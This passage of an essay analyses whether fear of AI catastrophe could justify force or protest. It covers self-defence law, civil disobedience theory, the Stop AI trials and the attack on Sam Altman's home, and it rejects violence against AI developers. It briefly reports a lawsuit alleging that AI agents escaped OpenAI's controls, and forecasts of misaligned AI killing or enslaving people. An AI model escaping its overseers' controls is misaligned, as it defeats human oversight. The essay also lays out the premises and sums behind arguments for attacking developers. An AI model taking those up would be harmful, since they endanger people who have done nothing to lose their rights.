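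In *State v Roeder* (2014), the Kansas Supreme Court rejected all three and upheld Roeder's conviction for murder, though it ordered a new sentencing hearing for unrelated reasons. It approved the trial judge's decision to exclude some of the evidence that Roeder's belief was honest. Imperfect defence applies only if the defendant's belief about the circumstances would have justified the killing had it been reasonable. Roeder's belief would not have justified the killing even if it had been reasonable, so proving that he held it honestly couldn't help him.

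This is why the choice between honest and reasonable belief often makes no difference when the threat is contested. Under either standard, a defendant who got the facts wrong can still have a defence, but only if her act would have been lawful had the facts been as she believed.

### Imminence

Roeder believed that unborn children would die within 22 hours, because Tiller had abortions scheduled for the next day. The Kansas Supreme Court held that a harm at some future time is not imminent, so even a reasonable belief in it would not have justified deadly force. A later Kansas statute, quoted by the Kansas Court of Appeals in *State v Uk*, still requires an "imminent use of unlawful force". The Model Penal Code is slightly more flexible and requires the defender to believe that force is immediately necessary against unlawful force on the present occasion.

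Someone who attacked an AI developer would usually have a weaker claim than Roeder, who could at least name the day he expected the harm to happen. Suppose the attacker believed there was a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. On the facts as he believed them to be, no attack was under way, and there was a 90% chance that none would come in that time. Even under an honest-belief rule, his forecast would not count as an imminent attack, because he did not believe that an attack was imminent.

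He might instead believe that a particular company would release a lethal system that night. If he was sincere, he might satisfy the trigger in England, but a jury would still ask whether injuring someone was a reasonable response. In New York, he would also have to show that a reasonable person could have believed it. In *Lumsden* (1911), the New York Court of Appeals excluded beliefs that rest on "mere fear or fancy or remote hearsay information". Published research is better evidence than a rumour, but a general forecast is still remote evidence about what one company would do that night.

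### The lawfulness of the target's conduct

American self-defence statutes usually allow force only against unlawful force. The law allowed abortions in Florida in 1994 and in Kansas in 2009. Roeder said the legal process was exhausted, but only after it had produced a result he rejected. The Kansas Supreme Court held that necessity could never excuse a premeditated killing to prevent future abortions, even if he was convinced that Tiller would break the rules for abortion providers. Courts have also rejected necessity claims by nonviolent protesters.

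The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and many states have since made most abortions crimes. In those states, the argument that abortion is lawful no longer protects a doctor in the same way. But someone who killed a doctor to prevent future abortions would still fail the imminence requirement, and could no longer say that the police had no power to intervene.

Building AI is also lawful, but the comparison with abortion is weaker. A state that permits abortion has authorised the act Roeder wanted to stop, whereas governments that permit AI research have not authorised the catastrophe some people fear from it. If a system were about to kill people, permission to build it would not make the killing lawful, just as a driving licence doesn't make it lawful to run somebody over.

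A defender could therefore argue that the threatened harm is unlawful even though the work is not. The defender would still have to connect that harm to the target. New York's statute covers force against a person who is himself using, or about to use, unlawful physical force. An engineer writing code isn't using physical force against anyone, and the harm might come years later from a system that other people had trained, released or misused.

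### Mistakes of fact and disagreement with the law

In their 1843 answers on the *M'Naghten* case, which *Oye* quotes, English judges compared two killers who are sane apart from one delusion. One believes that his victim is trying to kill him, and the law exempts him from punishment. The other believes that his victim has ruined his reputation and fortune, and kills him in revenge. He is guilty, because the law would not allow revenge even if his belief were true. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a defender can't claim self-defence as a justification if a misunderstanding of the criminal law is her only reason for thinking the force against her is unlawful.

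Roeder and Tiller could have agreed about what would happen in the clinic. They disagreed about whether it was murder, and Roeder's sincerity had no bearing on whether it was murder in law. Disputes over AI are more often about what will happen, and courts are willing to forgive honest mistakes about that kind of question. Someone who used force to stop a perceived AI threat would have a stronger claim of mistake of fact than Hill or Roeder did. Williams was acquitted on appeal because he had misunderstood which of two people was the attacker. Someone who wrongly thought he saw an engineer launching a lethal system would have made a similar mistake.

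A defendant who accurately repeats an expert's 10% estimate may have made no factual mistake. If he concludes that the estimate entitles him to injure an engineer, he is disagreeing with the law about when people may use force. A court has no reason to defer to him on that, however sincere he is.

In a state that requires reasonable belief, the defendant could call alarmed experts to show that his fear was reasonable, and the prosecution could call sceptics. Expert support would help show that the danger was worth taking seriously, but it would do little to show that this engineer was about to kill anyone or that injuring him would prevent it. If the defendant knew that other experts disagreed, that could also count against him. Under the Model Penal Code, reading their objections and consciously ignoring a serious chance that they were right would be evidence of recklessness.

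## Civil disobedience compared with force

A person who fears a contested threat can break the law without hurting anyone. Ana could chain the door of the dam's control room, sit in front of it and wait for the police. She would commit a crime and delay the gatekeeper for an hour or two, but most people would forgive that on much weaker evidence of a threat than they would need to forgive her for breaking his arm. It is less clear why they would, or how far their tolerance extends.

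### What counts as civil disobedience

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as public, nonviolent, conscientious and political law-breaking, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought that civil disobedience is justified in a nearly just society if

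- the injustice is substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote;
- ordinary appeals to the majority have failed;
- groups with equally good causes limit their combined disruption, so that respect for the law survives.

The requirement of clear injustice is a problem for anyone protesting about a contested threat. Rawls thought disputes over economic policy were usually unsuitable for civil disobedience, because informed people reasonably disagree about whether such policies are unjust. Informed people disagree at least as much about AI. But Rawls wanted clarity because he saw civil disobedience as an appeal to principles the majority already accepts. Almost everyone accepts that nobody should expose a village to a serious risk of drowning without its consent. If Ana demands an independent inspection, the public can support her without deciding whether she or Bruno is right.

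Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of the law that communicates a sincere and serious objection. Unlike Rawls, she does not require it to be entirely nonviolent, or require protesters to announce it in advance or accept punishment. Candice Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* (2018) defends both civil disobedience and some *uncivil* disobedience, which may be covert, evasive, offensive or violent. She argues that principles people cite in favour of obeying the law, including the duty to rescue others from danger, can also require breaking it.

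Neither account removes the need for evidence. A sincere objection can rest on a false belief, and a duty to rescue the villagers gives Ana a reason to act only if they may be in danger. The broader definitions also show that only particular features of an act, not the label "civil disobedience", could lower the standard of evidence.

David Lefkowitz deals with disagreement more directly. The argument of his *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience* (2007) runs roughly as follows:

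1. Citizens of a democracy reasonably disagree about what the law should be, so they need a procedure, such as majority voting, to settle it.
2. The result depends partly on luck, such as whether the losing side had enough time and money to make its case.
3. A right to take part in politics should reduce the influence of that luck where possible.
4. Public disobedience does so by letting the losing side continue to make its case after the vote.
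5. So citizens have a moral right to it, even when they are mistaken about the issue.

Lefkowitz argues that the state may penalize these protesters, but not condemn them as it condemns ordinary criminals. If he is right, Ana may sit in front of the door without first proving that her estimate is better than Bruno's. But her opponents would have the same right. Someone who thinks patients will die if AI is delayed could chain the doors of a regulator that blocked a new system. A society can tolerate both protests, but not both groups injuring each other's staff.

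### Why weaker evidence may be enough

These ideas support an argument for a lower standard:

1. The more harm an act would do if the agent were mistaken, the better her evidence must be.
2. If a nonviolent protester is mistaken, other people usually lose a little time or money, which someone can repay. An injured person may never recover.
3. She acts in public and explains herself, so others can point out her mistake.
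4. She waits for the police, so she bears much of the cost and has a reason to check her facts.
5. She leaves the decision to others. The project stops for good only if officials or voters come to agree with her.
6. So she needs weaker evidence than someone who uses force.

Suppose the 100 alarmed engineers all staged sit-ins instead of using force, which would have injured about 98 harmless gatekeepers. The sit-ins would disrupt about 98 safe dams for an hour and give the two villages in danger a chance of another inspection.

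The formula for weighing chances against stakes gives a similar result. As before, saving the village is worth 5,000 points. Suppose a sit-in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompting an inspection that prevents a real collapse, giving it an expected benefit of 5 points if the slope is going to fail. If the sit-in does 0.01 points of harm, a thousandth of the value of saving one life, it is worthwhile when the probability of a collapse exceeds 0.2% (0.01/5). Bruno's estimate is ten times that. Killing an innocent gatekeeper does 30 points of harm, so with the same chance of success, it would not be worthwhile even if a collapse were certain.

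The fifth premise also explains why the unilateralist's curse is less serious for protest. If twenty engineers are willing to stage sit-ins but do nothing more forceful, the most alarmed one can only ask everyone else to decide whether the threat is real.

The fourth premise is weaker. Willingness to go to jail is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Small disruptions also add up, and a city would stop working if a thousand groups blocked its roads over unlikely dangers. Rawls's condition on combined disruption addresses this by limiting the total without requiring proof from each protester.

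### Blockades, damaged property and bystanders

Protesters who blockade a company for a short time are asking it to reconsider. If they intend to stay until the company gives up, they are no longer leaving the decision to the public, and the fifth premise fails. They then need evidence good enough to justify imposing their conclusion on everyone else, though the company can at least restart its work if the protesters turn out to be wrong.

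Some blockades trap people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2024, seven pro-Palestinian protesters shut down traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The trapped drivers had a complaint whether or not the protesters were right about Gaza. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026), a jury convicted all seven of false imprisonment, and the judge declared a mistrial on a felony charge. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) reports that prosecutors decided against a retrial after the protesters received jail terms.

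The delay a blockade causes can also kill people. Suppose a blockade holds up 10,000 people for an hour, and one traveller in 100,000 needs hospital treatment so urgently that the delay would be fatal. Each blockade causes 0.1 deaths on average, so ten blockades cause an average of one death. Protesters can reduce the danger by leaving a lane open for ambulances. If they don't, they impose a risk of death on strangers who have done nothing to lose their rights, and they need evidence almost as good as a defender would need to justify using force.

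Damage to property varies just as much. Two supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil sprayed water-based paint on Oxford's Radcliffe Camera in 2023, which endangered nobody. Wrecking the pumps that protect a town from flooding could kill people. Break-ins fall between these extremes because they increase the risk of a confrontation with guards or police, even if the activists plan to hurt nobody. Johnson (2026), in *R v Charlotte Head and others sentencing remarks*, described the actions of the British group Palestine Action as ranging from trespass to burglary and criminal damage. The judge found no evidence that any of the group's actions before 2024 had involved violence against the person, and so treated such violence as separate from even serious damage.

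### What a scientific consensus adds

Climate protesters can cite a scientific consensus. In 2021, the United Nations' climate panel called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the planet, and scientists can check their models against more than a century of measurements. AI protesters have nothing comparable. Wynd Kaufmyn of the protest group Stop AI said in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" (KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert later put the chance of even a smaller catastrophe by 2030 at only 1% if AI progress was rapid, which could be called a credible risk but is far from a prediction that the catastrophe will happen.

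The climate consensus covers only part of what a protester needs to show. Scientists agree that people are warming the planet and that this will do great harm. But whether a particular oil licence is unjust is partly a political question, and climate science can't establish that blocking a road will help. AI protesters have weaker evidence of the threat and the same difficulty showing that their protest will help.

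To justify a brief, open protest, protesters need only show that the danger deserves a public decision. The expert surveys support that much. Khan (2026) also reports, in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers have called for international coordination to slow frontier AI. Their petition can't show what most researchers think, but it makes the concern hard to dismiss as eccentric.

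Some AI protests don't depend on a contested prediction of catastrophe. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police arrested 13 students in August 2026 who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Khan lists their concerns as jobs, water use and political influence. Kaufmyn, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, complained about surveillance and lost jobs as well as extinction. Claims about jobs, water use, surveillance and political influence need evidence too, but people can assess them without forecasting human extinction.

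### How courts treat protesters' beliefs

Under England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a defence if she honestly believed that the owner would have consented to the damage if he had known about it and its circumstances. Some climate protesters argued that owners would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis. In March 2024, the Court of Appeal largely rejected this argument in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 2023)*. It held that the circumstances must be directly linked to the damage, such as its time, place and extent. They don't include the protester's political beliefs or her reasons for holding them, so evidence about the effects of climate change is inadmissible on this point. The belief in consent still only has to be honest.

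Before the trial, the judge in the Radcliffe Camera case ruled out both this defence and an argument about proportionality. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the two protesters received suspended sentences in September 2026.

Even agreement that the threat exists may not help protesters in court. *After Punitive Sentences of Climate Activists* (Worthington, 2024) describes a trial in which the prosecution accepted that climate change was an "existential threat to humanity", but Judge Hehir told the court that the defendants' views about it were "entirely irrelevant" to whether they were guilty. A defendant in a case about Manchester Airport, who pleaded self-defence and necessity, explains in openDemocracy that protesters must put forward a recognised legal defence if they want jurors to consider their motives.

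Motives can matter more at sentencing. In *R v Jones* (2006), Lord Hoffmann described a British convention under which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, and courts take their conscientious motives into account. The convention doesn't guarantee leniency, and in the airport case the judge considered immediate prison sentences "necessary and proportionate" (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others*, 2025).

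American protesters usually rely on the defence of *necessity*, which excuses or justifies a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In *United States v Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled out this defence for *indirect* civil disobedience, where protesters break a law other than the one they object to. The court reasoned that protesters can always lobby Congress instead. State courts have been more open to the defence. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016 after decades of lawful campaigning. A state appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had not let the jury consider necessity. In Massachusetts in 2018, a judge accepted the necessity argument of 13 pipeline protesters, though prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions.

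Climate defendants can usually prove that the danger is real. They have more trouble proving that it was an emergency, that their act would help and that they had no lawful alternative. A defendant who cites danger from AI has to prove all of that and also persuade the court that the danger exists.

### The Stop AI prosecutions

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent international ban on AI development. Two of its members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, faced charges for blocking OpenAI's entrance twice and a nearby road once in September and October 2024. Stop AI announced a trial date in January 2025 and said the men would plead necessity, because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone".

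On 22 February 2025, while those charges were pending, Stop AI members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and others refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains.

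Kaufmyn, Kirchner and Reichstadter admitted what they had done and said they wanted a trial to publicise the danger. Their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage, but a judge threw out the subpoena in December 2025. That month, police arrested Reichstadter again for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Kirchner had already split from the group and missed a hearing, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

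Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, stood trial alone in 2026, the first Stop AI member tried in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn. In June, the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference charge because of First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

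The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August and is apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI (IBTimes UK, *Regain Your Humanity*, 2026). No verdict against Kirchner or Reichstadter appears in the coverage of her trial.

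Neither the district attorney nor Gazetteer SF records whether the judge told the jury that it could acquit on grounds of necessity. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), jurors were unconvinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Russell's appearance also suggests that they heard at least some of the argument. By contrast, the judge in Elon Musk's civil case against OpenAI barred testimony about extinction but let Russell discuss risks she found credible (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*). OpenAI had tried to exclude his testimony, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" (The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*). Extinction was less relevant to that case because it was about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

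Necessity was a difficult defence for Kaufmyn. In April 2026, a California appeals court rejected it in *People v Hsiung*, a trespass case against animal rights activists. According to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court required an emergency with no lawful alternative, and treated the activists' advance planning as evidence that there was no emergency. Stop AI had also planned its protest, and the police had offered a lawful alternative a few feet away. KQED notes that 22 February was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed. Locking an empty office was therefore very unlikely to delay a dangerous AI system.

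But several of these facts make the protest a good example of civil disobedience. It was open, it inconvenienced few people, and it was aimed at the public. Chaining doors can be dangerous in a fire, though the risk is smaller when a building is closed. To claim necessity, the protesters had to describe themselves as stopping a disaster, when they were mainly trying to persuade others to stop it. At a press conference before the trial, the AI researcher David Krueger made the same mistake when he said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", because he treated a disputed forecast as a visible attack.

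### How the evidence needed rises with the act

The table applies these considerations to Ana.

| What Ana does | What happens if she is mistaken | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | People worry needlessly until someone corrects her | An honest account of the evidence, including Bruno's estimate |
| Blocks the door for an hour | The filling starts slightly late | A serious possibility of disaster that officials have not properly examined |
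| Blocks the door until the company abandons the dam | A safe project fails without a public decision | A danger that independent experts broadly accept, and officials who refuse to act on it |
| Blocks the only road to a hospital | A bystander may die | Evidence almost as strong as for force |
| Injures the gatekeeper | A harmless man suffers | Strong evidence of the threat and of either his liability or a lesser-evil justification, and no milder option |

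The standard of evidence rises most between the second row and the third, although both acts are nonviolent. A protester who leaves the decision to others can rely on a possibility that experts dispute, but their disagreement counts heavily against her if she tries to settle the matter herself. Injuring someone raises the standard further, because she then needs evidence about a particular person as well as about the danger.

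Current evidence about AI is good enough to justify public warnings and brief, open obstruction, but much less adequate to justify a blockade meant to shut a company down, especially while lawful options remain. In November 2026, four organisations asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and that companies were investigating thousands of similar incidents. The suit may fail, but if it goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask the court to make the companies hand over internal evidence, which they could not get through a blockade.

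## The argument over violence among people worried about AI

Blockades by the group Stop AI hurt nobody, but in November 2025 the group warned AI companies that one of its own founders might be dangerous. Five months later, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the prominent people who fear extinction from AI condemn such violence. Some critics think that anyone who really held that fear would support violence.

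### Two cases in San Francisco

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In a response quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI disavowed his actions and said he had disappeared from his home. It said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted the security teams of the major AI companies. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, and no court has tested the accusations.

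The attack on Altman's home took place on 10 April 2026 and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he attacked the house and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Attorney's Office also alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company (Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

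Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). She told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for that. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. As of July, neither case had gone to trial.

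### The charge that belief implies violence

In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a public lecture on the danger. He put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage, at perhaps 20%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why researchers who believe such things don't "spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". He may be half joking, but other critics say seriously that anyone who believed in likely extinction would be bombing AI companies. Spelled out, their argument is roughly:

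1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. The people developing it are liable to defensive harm.
3. Attacking them would prevent the catastrophe, or at least make it much less likely.
4. Nothing milder would.
5. Anyone may use force against liable people when only force can prevent a far greater harm.
6. So anyone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone should support violence against its developers.

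Some critics conclude from this argument that people who warn of extinction but don't attack anyone are insincere. Others conclude that the warnings are dangerous and should stop. Both groups overlook that a belief in extinction is only the argument's first premise, and that a person can accept it and reject any of the others.

| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| The danger is small, or too uncertain to call probable | Premise 1 |
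| Most people at AI companies have done nothing to lose their rights | Premise 2 |
| Development would continue, and attacks would make the danger worse | Premise 3 |
| Laws, treaties, lawsuits and protest could still work | Premise 4 |
| Private individuals may not kill, even to prevent a catastrophe | Premise 5 |
| People who feel sure of premises 1 to 4 are often wrong | That anyone may act alone on their own confidence in them |

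The second premise fails for most of the people an attack would endanger. Even if a chief executive were liable, a cleaner or security guard in his building would not be. The fourth premise is also doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a machine built abroad could kill people just as easily. They later added restrictions on exporting chips, and he was surprised by how willing politicians were to listen. One amended proposal won't persuade someone who thinks lobbying is hopeless, but even if they are right, it doesn't follow that violence would succeed.

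History also counts against the charge of insincerity. As Yudkowsky points out, many people in the 1940s expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in a war that would kill their families. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have stopped the spread. Christiano could likewise believe his estimate and think he can reduce the danger more from inside OpenAI. Even if he is mistaken about that, it isn't evidence that he is pretending.

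In another version of the charge, critics argue that a belief must be false because it supposedly justifies violence. This is a fallacy, because whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system, and an unwelcome moral conclusion can't change that. The conclusion does affect how much evidence someone needs before acting on the belief.

### Whether an attack would reduce the danger

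Yudkowsky accepts the first premise more firmly than almost anyone, but he denies the third. He argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies, and those companies would buy the chips. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. He compares attacking a developer to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the cancer however sure you were of the diagnosis.

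The comparison is a little unfair, since AI executives affect AI and puppies have no connection with cancer. A short delay could also have some value if campaigners used the time well. Suppose they have a 20% chance of securing an effective treaty over the next five years, spread evenly over 60 months. An attack that delayed dangerous AI by one month would add about a third of a percentage point to their chances. But if it also made governments a fiftieth less likely to agree to a treaty, their chances would fall by 0.4 points, more than the delay had added. Yudkowsky's claim that attacks achieve nothing is therefore too strong, though they probably do more harm than good.

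*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues against violence solely on the basis of its consequences. Attacks might frighten executives into speeding up development, and companies might cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and silence employees who raise concerns. Governments might move decisions about AI into secret military settings. China, whose cooperation any worldwide limit on AI would need, might refuse to deal with a movement it associated with terrorism. Even someone who already put the chance of extinction at 98% would have reason to avoid violence if it would raise that chance to 99%.

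Some readers objected that a violent faction would probably present itself as separate from the mainstream, and that the environmental movement has survived its own extremists. Another pointed out that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to argue their case in public, so mistakes in the argument against it may go uncorrected. The post's author conceded this, and had left out the best case for violence for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That precaution was sensible, but it makes the lack of published rebuttals weak evidence that the argument is correct.

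### Force by states and force by individuals

Yudkowsky does support the use of force by governments. In *TIME* magazine in 2023, he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics often describe this as a call to bomb data centres, and some have treated it as a disguised invitation to private attacks.

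His proposal is more limited than that. Countries would gather the specialised chips into a few supervised sites and warn everyone not to build others. If a government built one anyway and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers could destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks lawful force differs morally from other violence because it comes from a few known sources and follows rules that ordinary people can learn and obey to stay safe, which they couldn't do if anyone might attack them over a forecast.

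Such force would meet Bolinger's publicity and burdens conditions, because someone who built a secret data centre after a worldwide ban would know the rule and could have obeyed it, whereas an engineer who works at a legal company today has broken no such rule.

Force is not legitimate just because a state uses it. In seventeenth-century England, Parliament fought the king partly because he had broken the rules that were supposed to bind him, and a government that ignores its own laws can be as unpredictable as a vigilante. Governments that enforced an AI treaty would also be acting on a contested threat. A strike could kill technicians who had no say in the project, or start a war, and a country that never signed the treaty could fairly object to being bound by it. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore needs much better evidence than a treaty that relied only on inspections. It still has advantages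 over a private attack, since governments could examine the evidence together, issue warnings and give the builders time to stop.

### Evidence from other movements

Opponents of violence often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, as Stop AI's members used to. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on strikes, boycotts, protests and similar tactics. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported much lower success rates for recent campaigns, both violent and nonviolent.

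| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| From 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Chenoweth and Stephan explain this mainly by participation. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 active members, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. Parents, older people and cautious people can join a strike, and soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours, whereas a lone attacker has none of these advantages.

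The comparison can't show that choosing nonviolence caused the success. Rebels may turn to arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but no study can adjust for every difference. Many campaigns in the nonviolent group also included some fighting. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation.

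Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) gives better evidence of cause and effect. Wasow studied the violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, making use of rain that kept some American cities quieter than others. He estimates that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. This supports the fear of a backlash, though riots in many cities may affect voters differently than one attack on a businessman.

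Experiments show less evidence of a backlash. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read about real or invented protests. Reading about nonviolent protests made people more favourable to the cause (d = 0.25, a small effect), while reading about violent ones had no clear effect (d = −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). But these studies measured opinions, and a violent group might get its way by frightening people who dislike it.

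In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the United States had listed as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst.

None of this research is about AI. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied wanted to replace governments, whereas people worried about AI mostly want governments to regulate an industry. The groups Abrahms studied were organised and had years to pursue their aims, so one person could probably achieve less than they did. The evidence favours nonviolence, but it doesn't show that violence always fails. If a movement tells its members that it does, a single counterexample could discredit its argument.

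### What the protest groups have promised

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. It prohibits violence and rejects law-breaking. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation PauseAI US, says she expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law. After the alarm over Kirchner, PauseAI US described its mission as delivering "a moral message, never a threat" (*OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*).

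Stop AI accepts illegal protest but not violence, and it counts damage to property as violence. Its current leaders describe themselves as "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements". The group removed both founders in 2025. City Journal, although critical of anti-AI activism, credits the group for publicising Kirchner's disappearance and alerting police. One commenter on the PauseAI US statement, however, thought it inappropriate for Stop AI to include "We WILL win" in a message to people who feared for their safety.

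Both groups had contact with Moreno-Gama, though each says he was never a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its public chat server over two years, none of them explicitly calling for violence. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says that he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after moderators told him it would. If Stop AI's account is right, its rule kept talk about violence off the forum, but the group had no control over what he did after he left.

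### Which reasons for nonviolence survive stronger evidence

People can sign the same promise of nonviolence for different reasons. Some may think violence doesn't work, others may distrust their own judgement, and others may think attacking people is wrong even when it would work. If evidence of the danger became much stronger, some of these reasons would weaken more than others.

Someone who opposes violence only because she thinks it fails need not change her mind when the danger grows. A larger danger doesn't make an attack more likely to prevent it, and it makes an attack that backfires more harmful. But her objection depends on a guess about politics. Suppose preventing extinction is worth 80 billion points, at 10 points a life. She thinks an attack has a 60% chance of raising the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The attack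 then has an expected value of −1.6 million points. If she swaps the two probabilities, the expected value becomes +1.6 million, far more than the 30 points that the earlier model subtracts for killing an innocent person. A small change in her political opinions would therefore turn her from an opponent of violence into a supporter.

Distrust of one's own judgement is a more stable reason to reject violence. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to be good at inventing noble reasons for seizing power, so they should keep certain rules even when breaking one seems best. This reason would be somewhat weaker if nearly all experts agreed that the danger was real, because a defender would no longer be setting her opinion against theirs and the unilateralist's curse would be less severe. She could still be wrong about whether an attack would help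 or whom it would hurt. Evidence that convinced nearly every expert would probably also persuade governments to act, which would make private force less necessary.

A principled objection to violence can take two forms. Pacifists reject all violence, so no evidence about AI could change their minds, but they would also have to tell Ana not to bruise the gatekeeper's arm even when 500 people are otherwise certain to drown. A more common principle forbids attacking people who are not liable. Better evidence that AI is dangerous wouldn't show what a particular engineer has done or could have foreseen, so it wouldn't defeat this objection either. The principle could allow an exception if killing one innocent person were certain to save everyone else, but no attacker has ever had grounds for that certainty about AI.

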